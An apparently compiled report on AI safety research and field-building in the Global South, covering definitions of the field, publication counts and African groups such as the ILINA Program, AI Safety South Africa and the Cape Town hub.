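# AI safety research and communities in the Global South

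## What do "Global South" and "AI safety" mean here, and how did this work begin?

AI safety is the field of research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The work ranges from laboratory tests of single models to proposals for international agreements. Most of the organisations that do this work, and most of its funders, are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Since the early 2020s, people in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia have set up their own groups, courses and research programmes, usually with little money and few experienced colleagues nearby.

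Many of the early groups had roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The movement gave AI safety many of its first researchers and much of its first funding. Its members also worked hard at field-building, which means drawing people into a research field and keeping them there through courses, local groups, fellowships and grants. Much of that effort stayed close to the hubs. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) cites a September 2023 hiring round at Open Philanthropy, a large US funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. For AI policy posts, the funder preferred people who specialised in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China.

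Governments became involved later. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) traces the first AI safety institutes to the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up these government-backed bodies to test advanced models and study their risks. As of August 2025, no African country had one.

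### Which countries the term covers

"Global South" has no fixed membership. The closest thing to an official list is the *Country classification* from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, which sorts economies into "developing" and "developed". The developing group broadly includes Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, prefers the term "Global Majority" and includes Africa, the Caribbean, Latin America, the Middle East, Oceania, and Central, South and Southeast Asia, but not East Asia.

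Here the Global South means Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. It excludes the Caribbean and the Pacific islands, where Okolo found that efforts to coordinate AI safety had barely begun by early 2025. It also excludes the Middle East, whose richest states are in a different position. Okolo cites $500 million of investment in AI by the United Arab Emirates, which sponsors a family of large models.

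Organisers often write "Global South" instead of "low- and middle-income countries", but the two labels don't cover exactly the same countries. Chile, Uruguay, Costa Rica and Panama are usually counted in the Global South, yet the World Bank classed them as high-income economies for the year to June 2026. The Bank also updates its income groups every July. According to its *Who moves up and why?*, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam rose to upper-middle income in 2026, and Togo left the low-income group mainly because new census results cut its estimated population by 11.7%. That raised Togo's income per head on paper but didn't change what a researcher in Lomé can afford.

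Of the countries excluded here, China is the hardest to exclude on labels alone. UNCTAD includes it in developing Asia, and the World Bank classifies it as upper-middle income. Its government also claims to act for the Global South. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that President Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 and presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South". The dispatch reports 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Laos and Pakistan.

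This report leaves China out because of its place in the AI industry. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan observed in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that China was the only country outside the Global North with leading AI companies. Xinhua valued China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025. China also has its own AI safety field. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has announced a 2026 report on the state of the Chinese field and a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. Researchers in Nairobi or Lima, unlike those in Beijing, do not work near companies that train frontier models, and Chinese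 work would probably far outnumber theirs in any joint count.

Singapore raises the opposite problem, since it is in Southeast Asia but rich. Its income per person was $74,750 in 2024, compared with $4,910 in Indonesia and $1,220 in Myanmar, according to World Bank figures reported by BusinessWorld. Authors classify it inconsistently. Abungu and colleagues count it in the Global South, while Okolo seems to leave it out of the Global Majority, since she calls India the first Global Majority country to launch a safety institute, in January 2025, when Singapore already had one. Conditions in Singapore's universities are also a poor guide to those in Manila or Phnom Penh, so the rest of this report discusses Singapore only for its work in the region, where it runs a safety institute and, by Okolo's count, has issued 25 AI governance initiatives.

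### Narrow and broad AI safety

In its narrow sense, "AI safety" covers loss of human control over AI, models with dangerous capabilities (such as the ability to help design biological weapons), and catastrophic misuse. Abungu and colleagues use the term this way. They consider only risks that could do "serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale", and only systems that outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans based on a model of the real world, and have strategic awareness.

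The broad sense of AI safety covers any serious harm from AI, including deployment harm, which arises when a particular institution or society uses a system. For example, a lender's algorithm might wrongly refuse people credit. Segun and colleagues use the broad sense. They list risks such as facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, which activists fear the state could use for surveillance, and the AI-altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections.

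The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad sense in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). Under what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They find that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, yet often talk and act as though the Catastrophic Conception were true.

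Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a definition should explain why the accepted research programmes belong together and help to reduce harm in practice. In their view, the aim of reducing harm connects work as different as interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) and proposals for licensing. If a definition pushes bias or misinformation to the margins, the people who study those subjects lose their say over research priorities and policy, and people suffer harm that could have been prevented. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that even their definition excludes a good deal. For example, research on who may legitimately hold power over others through AI need not aim at reducing harm.

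Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment for governments, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They reasoned that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a United Nations scientific panel would take up wider concerns. Their scope is still wider than the narrow sense of AI safety, because they kept chapters on labour markets and human autonomy. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw took a broader view, tying AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness.

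The choice changes who counts as a safety researcher. The paper by Segun and colleagues was signed by 25 people, including staff of universities in Ghana and South Africa and of several policy institutes. Under the broad definition, the paper is AI safety research and all 25 have contributed to the field. Under the narrow definition, most of its contents don't count, so the paper no longer shows that they do safety research. Two of them, Cecil Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan, would still qualify because they also wrote the 2023 paper on global catastrophe. Others may qualify through work published elsewhere.

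Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, reports that people most often react to that job description with a polite pause, as if to ask whether it is really AI safety. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African AI policy, finds that where national frameworks and public statements raise safety at all, they overwhelmingly concern disinformation, data privacy, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Most of these concerns count as safety only under the broad definition. The choice of definition cannot settle whether such risks deserve more attention than loss of control. Counts and claims that depend on the definition are labelled "narrow" or "broad" below.

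### The first years, as one organiser saw them

In a June 2023 essay, the Brazilian organiser Renan Araújo described how this work began. He had spent the previous year on Condor Camp, a talent search among Brazilian university students, and had talked with dozens of people running related projects in other low- and middle-income countries. He used "low- and middle-income countries" to mean developing countries with practically no AI safety community. He divided the period into three phases.

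The first phase, one of growth, lasted until November 2022. Funding was fairly easy to get, even for experiments, and many projects outside the United States and Europe started with it. Bright generalists from effective altruism could lead a project without deep knowledge of AI. The stakes seemed low because most of these countries had no clear role in building advanced AI. A project was worth running if it found talented people or taught organisers something about a new place.

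The hard part was persuading people that AI risk mattered. Organisers mostly presented it through longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today. In countries with pressing problems of poverty and health, this invited an awkward comparison with present needs. Araújo thought it better to show how an unlikely event could worsen familiar problems, as the COVID-19 pandemic had by disrupting schools, health systems and economic growth.

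In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had been major donors to effective altruist causes, and a considerable share of the money for field-building disappeared. Other grantmakers became wary and slowed their funding for a time. Racism and sexual harassment scandals involving prominent people in the effective altruism movement further damaged its reputation. Many projects in poorer countries slowed, paused or shut down.

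The crisis hit these projects hardest, Araújo argued, partly because many were experiments, and he guessed that experiments lost most when funders became cautious. Their organisers were also less able to wait through months of uncertainty, he wrote, because young people in these countries more often help pay their family's bills and many believe they will get few chances at a career. Some projects received grants after the worst had passed, but by then people had moved on or no longer wanted to take the risk.

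Reputation also mattered more where the field had no local history. A student in Oxford or Berkeley could point to an established research institute nearby, but a professor elsewhere might know AI safety only through the scandals. Araújo had heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico who warned newcomers that the work resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. But he credited some organisers in India with using the lull to learn and plan.

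Araújo saw wider acceptance of AI safety from March 2023. ChatGPT had already drawn attention to AI, and that month the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Soon Brazil's national news was reporting warnings from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Organisers could now make their case without a long discussion of future generations, and AI safety began to separate from effective altruism. Condor Camp moved from a mix of causes towards AI. Open Philanthropy resumed its grants, though money remained scarcer than before the crash and projects had to meet a higher standard to receive it. Araújo welcomed the higher standard because he thought careless field-building could do harm.

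This is one man's view, which he called a rough draft. He did not say how many projects opened or closed. Many of the people he consulted were building effective altruism groups rather than AI safety ones, and the period of acceptance had begun only three months before he wrote. His account of the crisis could plausibly apply well beyond Brazil, since late grants and family bills cause similar problems in many places, but his evidence is anecdotal.

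Later events fit his picture of a recovery. *Building the field of AI safety*, an online index of posts on the subject, lists a May 2024 call for applications to an AI Safety Careers Course in India. In February 2025, Okolo named the ILINA Program and AI Safety Cape Town in Africa, AI Safety Asia in Southeast Asia, and impactRIO and AI Safety Colombia in Latin America. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda nominated expert advisers to Bengio and colleagues for the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Control over the technology has not spread in the same way. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 map of that region's work, calls its countries "consumer nations" with little influence over deployment rules, computing power or access to models.

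## How much AI safety research comes from the Global South?

Published counts suggest that the Global South's share is small, though none covers the whole field. The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks English-language research. ETO uses a broad definition of safety and lists the ten countries that produced the most AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. India is the only Global South country on the list, ranking fifth with 2,327 articles, or 4% of the world total.

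The United States leads with 11,829 articles, or 21%. Japan is tenth with 931, so no country in Africa or Latin America produced more. The list stops at ten, so it doesn't show how close Brazil or South Africa came to Japan's figure.

The table gives ETO's figures for the six largest producers. "Highly cited" articles are the 10% from each year with the most citations, and the last column shows the share of each country's articles that are highly cited.

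| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as % of country's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
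| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |

India's growth of 1,481% means that it published almost 16 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019. It started from a small base. India published 2,327 articles over all six years, so it can't have published more than about 138 in 2019.

It is harder to tell whether research is spreading away from the United States. An earlier analysis, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the American share at 30% for 2018 to 2023, well above the latest 21%. But the two periods share five years, so a real change could hardly be that large. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* offers a likelier explanation, the project's improved data on where authors work.

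### Why Indian articles have fewer citations

Indian safety articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48.1 for American ones. Part of the gap exists because India's output grew so fast that a larger share of its articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations.

The count of highly cited articles removes the effect of age, because ETO compares each article only with others from the same year, according to its *Documentation*. India has 100 highly cited articles out of 2,327, or 4.3%, and the United States has 1,643 out of 11,829, or 13.9%. An American article is therefore about three times as likely to be highly cited as an Indian one.

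Quality may be part of the reason, but citations also depend on professional connections. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied the authorship of 692 papers on AI bias and found that the United States and the United Kingdom collaborated most often, with 29 joint papers. India was among the ten most productive countries but had a small place in the co-authorship network. They argue that researchers prefer to work with already prominent people, which keeps attention on the established centres. Papers from elsewhere may get fewer readers, regardless of their quality.

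Citation counts also depend on the subject. In the same set of papers, the median was 13 for general work on fairness and 3 for work on recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos. A country that specialises in a less-cited subject will have fewer citations even if its research is just as good. ETO's country tables don't separate safety articles by subject, so they can't show how much this affects India.

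Averages also depend heavily on a few famous papers. Shrestha and colleagues found a mean of 93.5 citations per paper but a median of only 9. A few famous papers probably raise the American average for safety too. Articles with an author at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, make up about 5% of the American total but receive about 10% of its citations.

Most of the gap seems to reflect a broader difference in how often Indian and American AI research is cited. Across all AI research, ETO reports 11.4 citations per article for India and 33.9 for the United States. About 6% of Indian AI articles are highly cited, compared with 16% of American ones. The gap is somewhat wider in safety.

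### What the count includes and misses

The count depends first on what qualifies as safety research. ETO includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with "minimal adverse side effects". That covers alignment with human intentions, bias, explainability and robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or designed to fool it). An article on explaining a medical image classifier's output would count, even if it had nothing to do with loss of control. The Indian figure is therefore a poor measure of how much safety research in the narrow sense India produces.

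But the definition also leaves out work that matters in the Global South. ETO normally excludes research agendas, and work on public policy is less likely to qualify. Segun and colleagues wrote their African agenda as a contribution to AI safety, but it probably wouldn't count because it is both a research agenda and a work on public policy.

A computer model classifies articles using the definition. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and the developers then built the model from keyword rules and similar clues. They kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time on test articles. The model still labels some unrelated articles as safety research, and ETO describes all its safety figures as estimates.

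Each article counts for the countries where its authors work, not the countries they come from. If a researcher from Lagos takes a job in Toronto, her later articles count for Canada. An article with authors in both cities counts once for Nigeria and once for Canada, even if one author did nearly all the work. ETO explains that articles listing no institution count towards the world total but not towards any country. The country counts therefore probably miss some independent researchers, who may be more common where few universities or institutes employ people to work on safety.

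ETO counts only work with an English title or abstract, so it can include a Portuguese article with an English abstract but not one entirely in Portuguese. It also covers academic literature but not blog posts, where safety researchers publish a good deal of their work. Adding blog posts wouldn't necessarily raise the Global South's share, because researchers in Berkeley and London write many of them.

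### Papers at the leading conferences

Another count, from 2026, is closer to the narrow definition because it puts fairness, reliability and explainability in separate categories. Its compilers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The annual number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not including that year's NeurIPS, which was still to come.

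Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended, with 457. Only 26 papers were about policy and governance. The count excludes workshop papers, preprints and reports, which may be the easiest ways for a new group to publish.

The published results give no breakdown by country. They do show which safety organisations and funders were linked to the papers, but the compilers found these links by searching the full texts for names on a list they had chosen, so a Global South group missing from that list would not appear. About 600 papers were linked to at least one listed name. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was acknowledged in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, led the most papers, with 48.

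Most of the recent growth came from outside this network. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could retrieve, only 150 were linked to an organisation or funder on the list. These figures don't show whether many or almost none of the other 804 came from Indian or Brazilian universities.

Someone could calculate the Global South's share of the safety papers, because the compilers published their data, with a link from each paper to its conference record. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) matched papers from the same three conferences to their authors' countries and to World Bank income groups, and split the credit for each paper equally among the institutions involved. The same method could be applied to the safety papers, and would avoid giving a country full credit for a small part in a large collaboration.

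### Is the imbalance peculiar to safety?

India publishes a much larger share of the world's AI research than of its safety research. ETO counts 186,797 Indian AI articles from 2019 to 2024, or 10% of the world total, which puts India third behind China and the United States. Only about 1.2% of those articles are on safety, compared with 4.5% of American AI articles.

Bias in AI systems can cause harm wherever a bank or hospital uses them, and researchers can study much of it without access to the most advanced models. If the narrow definition of safety kept the Global South out of safety research, one might expect research on AI bias to be spread more evenly across regions.

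Shrestha and colleagues found that research was concentrated in the United States. Authors at American institutions contributed to 389 of the 692 papers (56%) and were first authors of 48.7%. India contributed to 25 papers (3.6%), close to its 4% share of safety articles, which still made it the largest contributor among the under-represented regions.

They also calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.78, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every country leads the same number of papers, to 1, when one country leads them all. This covers only the 52 countries that contributed, so including countries with no papers would raise it. The American lead was greatest in general work on fairness, where 58.3% of papers had a first author in the United States. The team regards this as the most worrying result because researchers in other areas, such as health, borrow their definitions and tests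 from that work.

*Whose fairness?* relies on databases that mainly index English-language publications from richer countries. The paper acknowledges that this exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, but says wider coverage would probably not reverse it. It cites a separate analysis of fairness in health AI, which found that 82.2% of authors were from high-income countries. Most of the team behind *Whose fairness?* work at a research centre in Nepal, but the paper would not count as safety research under ETO's definition, which excludes studies of who publishes what.

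A smaller comparison had a similar result. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) recorded where researchers work in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Researchers at Asian institutions made up an average of 10% in bias, fairness and ethics, compared with 26.5% in twelve other topics. South America had none in any topic, and Africa had 2% in bias, 2% in speech recognition and none in the rest. The percentages for individual topics are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 people per topic, so Africa's 2% may be a single person. The Asian figures also include China and Japan, so they are a poor guide to India or Indonesia alone.

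Research on bias has much the same imbalance as safety research, so a broader definition of safety would not remove it. India's share of both fields is well below its share of AI research as a whole. The comparison isn't fully independent, though, because ETO's safety count already includes research on bias.

### Where researchers live and come from

Counts of people could correct for emigration, but few figures are public. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships on AI safety and governance. It reports which other fellowships they attended, but not their nationality or country of residence. The underlying profiles might include more, but Clay shares them only on request because they contain personal information.

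The programmes' locations roughly show where people work, at least for a few months. MATS and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, account for just over half of the profiles (336 of 647). MATS runs its main programme in person, and most fellows go to Berkeley. For summer 2026, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* listed London as an alternative for people who could not get a US visa. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* required three months of full-time work in London and offered to sponsor temporary visas.

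This shows how a count by institution could miss fellows from Africa, Latin America or South and Southeast Asia, but not how many there are. A Kenyan who spends the summer at MATS and lists it as her affiliation on a paper may add to the American total, even if she then returns to Nairobi.

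## Who does AI safety research in Africa?

The best-established African groups working on catastrophic risk from AI are in Nairobi and Cape Town. They are small and put much of their effort into training people. Policy institutes such as Research ICT Africa and the Global Center on AI Governance work on AI safety in the broad sense, especially on harm to people's rights. The catastrophic-risk groups and the policy institutes share authors, a university partner and at least one researcher.

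### The ILINA Program

The ILINA Program in Nairobi looks for talented students and graduates across Africa and prepares them for research. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge who studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard. According to his Institute for Law & AI staff profile, *Cecil Abungu*, he has recently worked on legal liability for highly capable AI, algorithmic discrimination and what Global South countries can do about catastrophic risk.

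ILINA has run a seminar and a fellowship since 2022. The ILINA Program (2024) described both in a call for applications. The seminar was for undergraduates and lasted 12 weeks, in person in Nairobi or online for people elsewhere in Africa. The fellowship was for recent graduates who wanted a career in research. Fellows attended the seminar and then spent September to November on their own project, for at least 20 hours a week, with a mentor and a small stipend. Projects could be on AI governance, technical alignment, animal welfare or biological risks such as pandemics.

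The fellowship has since focused more on AI. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing for the 2026 round, describes a governance track and a technical track for work on AI and global catastrophic risks, with applications due in February. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas, including advice to African policymakers, for example on how the results of model tests should affect national policy.

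ILINA also has junior research scholars, including Grace Chege, who spoke at *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, a February 2025 webinar held by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Another, Gathoni Ireri, trained as a psychologist and studies how policy could limit manipulation by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan wrote the 2023 paper on whether countries that don't build advanced AI can still influence how it turns out.

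ILINA names only a few of the places its alumni have gone. In 2024 it listed the GovAI research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa. In an appeal on the fundraising website Manifund, it wrote that it had helped Africans into top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations. It gave no numbers there, so the share of participants who stay in the field is unknown. Some people around ILINA have moved towards the main hubs. By August 2025 Adan was at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to the author list in Segun and colleagues' African agenda.

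### AI Safety South Africa

AI Safety South Africa, led by Leo Hyams, runs courses, meetings and research projects from Cape Town. Okolo's list of early African groups included AI Safety Cape Town, which seems to be the same organisation under an older name.

Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal to donors, gives the fullest account of the group's record. The group had hosted two introductory AI safety courses with more than 100 participants each. The appeal credits Hyams with supporting at least ten people in their decisions to move into AI safety. They include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact (which runs AI safety courses), a MATS fellow, and people with papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences. The support could have been anything from months of mentoring to one useful conversation, and some of the ten might have made the move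 anyway.

The group's technical work is mostly on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. Hyams led a team of four that completed four bounties, or paid tasks, for the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The institute later gave the group a grant to study how to make such tests more scientific. Hyams was also lead author of a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper on predicting how AI systems will perform on long tasks. This matters to testers because a test that takes an AI agent days to finish is expensive to repeat.

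Other members have worked on similar problems. *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025), AI Safety South Africa's notice for an end-of-year meeting, lists a talk by Jaco Du Toit on cheaper substitutes for tests of whether an AI agent can copy itself and keep running without human help (autonomous replication). Brendon Chikavanga spoke about steering a language model by changing its internal state, and Karabo Mokoena spoke about what South Africa should borrow from the European Union's AI Act. Fifteen people attended, which is probably a better guide to the size of the active community than the hundreds who took an introductory course.

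Some members came through Condor Camp, a Brazilian talent programme that held a camp for 24 participants in South Africa in November 2024. The organisers reported on Manifund that six participants had founded the country's first university AI safety groups, four at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and two at Stellenbosch, near Cape Town. About two participants had worked on evaluations for the British institute through the Cape Town group. Groups this small can disappear when a few students graduate, but Stellenbosch University was still involved in March 2026, when its Policy Innovation Lab and AI Safety South Africa held a joint workshop there on AI safety, cooperative AI and governance.

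### The first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship

For its most ambitious project so far, AI Safety South Africa brought ten researchers to Cape Town for three months, from January to April 2026. They worked on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and of what can go wrong when many of them interact. Some of their projects could also address gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over more of the economy and government.

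AI Safety South Africa ran the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding and oversaw the research, and the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative was the academic partner. A fourth partner, Principles of Intelligence, had run similar fellowships elsewhere. Each fellow worked with an outside mentor, and research managers in Cape Town gave day-to-day guidance and career advice.

More than 1,000 people applied to the fellowship, and ten got a place. When the organisers appealed for donations in 2025, they had money for six fellows and thought 12 to 15 would be ideal, because a larger group would give each fellow more colleagues to learn from.

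Most of the ten fellows were not African. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists fellows from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, so at most four came from Africa if each of the other six countries had at least one fellow. None of the eight mentors it names works at an African institution. Their institutions include Google DeepMind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

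The organisers wanted an international group. They hoped to give African researchers a way into the field and to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to the British and American hubs for people who have trouble getting visas there. An Indian researcher, for example, may find it easier to spend three months in Cape Town than in Berkeley. This approach helps the Global South as a whole more than it increases the number of African researchers.

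The fellows presented their work to more than 80 guests at the University of Cape Town. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low showed Habermolt, a tool for group deliberation in which AI agents take part on people's behalf. They used it to explore whether the agents can draw out a person's views and represent them faithfully to other agents. Omer Abead presented a benchmark that tests whether an agent in a network can judge when it is appropriate to pass on private information. For instance, an assistant that books a medical appointment has to tell the clinic things it should not tell a restaurant.

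Akash Kundu's project was more theoretical and dealt with equilibria, situations in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This can change if the players can see how similar they are and decide on that basis. Two players that cooperate only with sufficiently similar partners may then have no reason to betray each other, because a player that switched to betrayal would no longer look similar. The idea applies better to AI systems than to people, since many AI agents may be copies of the same model.

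None of these three projects is specifically about Africa, and any of them could have been done in London. Hyams saw this as part of the achievement, writing that the fellowship had shown his group could run "world-class programmes from Cape Town". The evidence for that so far is posters and presentations by junior researchers, though published papers usually take longer than a few months.

The fellowship has at least attracted a successor. PIBBSS (2026), which brings people from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety, planned to run its fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. This would be its first programme in the Southern Hemisphere, after a previous round in London. It offered about 20 places, mainly to doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from any country.

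### The Cape Town hub

The University of Cape Town also hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The university and the Global Center on AI Governance launched it on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The Canadian and British governments fund it through the AI for Development programme. Maggie Gorman Vélez, of the Canadian funder, told IT-Online that the hub was one of 13 such laboratories worldwide.

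Its leaders are Jonathan Shock, who directs the university's AI Initiative, and Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center. Shock told IT-Online that much AI safety work elsewhere had focused on existential risks. He thought those risks were important but wanted more attention for neglected problems in African settings.

UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* describes plans to study gender-based violence that involves AI and to work with affected communities on ways of detecting harm. Researchers also plan to develop lightweight tools that detect disinformation in African languages, and red-teaming methods for AI systems trained in Africa. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave badly. A separate project would give researchers more computing power. None of these themes is about losing control of AI.

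The teaching plans are closer to AI safety in the narrow sense. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists two honours courses, which in South Africa follow a first degree. One is interdisciplinary, and the other, in the department of mathematics and applied mathematics, covers technical AI safety. The hub has places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. It also plans red-teaming workshops, quarterly hackathons, a course in AI diplomacy for African policymakers and free teaching materials for its sister laboratories.

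Much of this was still a plan when the university described it. The UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* page gives figures such as "6+" publications, more than 20 researchers trained and influence on policy in at least two African countries. These look like targets, because the page doesn't name any of the publications or countries.

One part of the research has begun. Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes meetings with community organisations to classify and record the harms AI causes to women and girls. An August 2026 notice on the university's website, for a master's fellowship in AI governance and "harm mapping", shows that the work continued into the second half of 2026. The notice appears beside a copy of the launch story, UCT AI Initiative's *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025).

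### The policy institutes and their links to the safety groups

The Global Center on AI Governance had 13 staff in its second year and counted more than 45 publications. Its largest project, the Global Index on Responsible AI, compares how countries protect human rights when they use and regulate AI. More than 150 researchers around the world collected evidence for the second edition. The centre also added questions about AI to a national survey of 3,095 South Africans, and found that around two-thirds had a very limited understanding of what the term means.

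The centre runs certificate courses with three South African universities. It also planned a free online course for 200 people, then expanded it to take more than 1,000 registrations. These courses cover ethics, law, economics and human rights, so they prepare people for policy work more than for research on advanced models.

Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute, has a project called Just AI that gathers evidence for fairer governance of AI in Africa. The institute's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026) presents algorithmic discrimination and the absence of Africans from data as central problems. The project also had a three-month fellowship in 2026, tied to a conference. According to the institute's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026), the fellowship was limited to four people who held a doctorate, or were studying for one, at a university in Southern Africa.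 The Cooperative AI fellowship took more than twice as many people, but Just AI reserved every place for researchers with ties to the region.

People from both sides wrote the African agenda for AI safety together. They include Shock, ILINA's Abungu, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa and seven people from the Global Center. Ireri, the ILINA scholar who studies manipulation, is also a research assistant at the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative. The initiative supports both the Cooperative AI fellowship and the hub, and the fellowship's organisers hoped their results would inform the hub's research. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* records a panel on safe AI in Africa that Malonza helped to moderate and in which a director of the Global Center took part.

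Most of this cooperation concerns institutions and policy, where the groups want similar things. A government that can test AI systems could detect either a biased lending model or a model that helps people make weapons. There is less sign of joint technical research on catastrophic risk.

The Global Center has also looked for partners outside Africa. In February 2026 it helped launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at a summit in India. The network's 15 members plan to share evidence of harm from AI. They include ITS Rio in Brazil and a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

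### Newer groups in Nigeria

AI Safety Hub Nigeria says it was founded in 2025 and wants to prepare Nigerians for AI safety careers. Its main programme, APEx, is a free four-week online course for students and people early in their careers. It covers technical alignment, governance and career options, and offers one-to-one help with applications to fellowships abroad. The group also wants student leaders to run AI safety hubs on university campuses.

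On its website, the group says this work is needed because of harms from deployed AI, such as credit decisions made without Nigerian data and content moderation that fails in Nigerian languages. But it wants its students to enter programmes such as MATS, which mainly work on advanced AI.

It is harder to establish how much the group has done. Its website advertises more than six university hubs but elsewhere describes a plan to start with four to six. It mentions a leadership team of six but names no one, and includes a request for money to cover the first year. Someone updated the site in 2026, since it cites that year's *International AI Safety Report*, but it doesn't give the number of APEx graduates or list any dated events. It is safest to regard the group as a start-up with a detailed plan.

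A separate group, AI Safety Nigeria, has run courses on alignment, failures of oversight and catastrophic risk for researchers, policymakers and practitioners.

### Kenya's place in the international network

Kenya was the only African country to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* describes the network's purpose as improving the science of AI safety and helping its members collaborate on research and testing. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network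 Launch*.

In August 2025, Segun and colleagues listed Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as the five African states with meaningful activity on AI safety. They included Kenya although it had no safety institute of its own.

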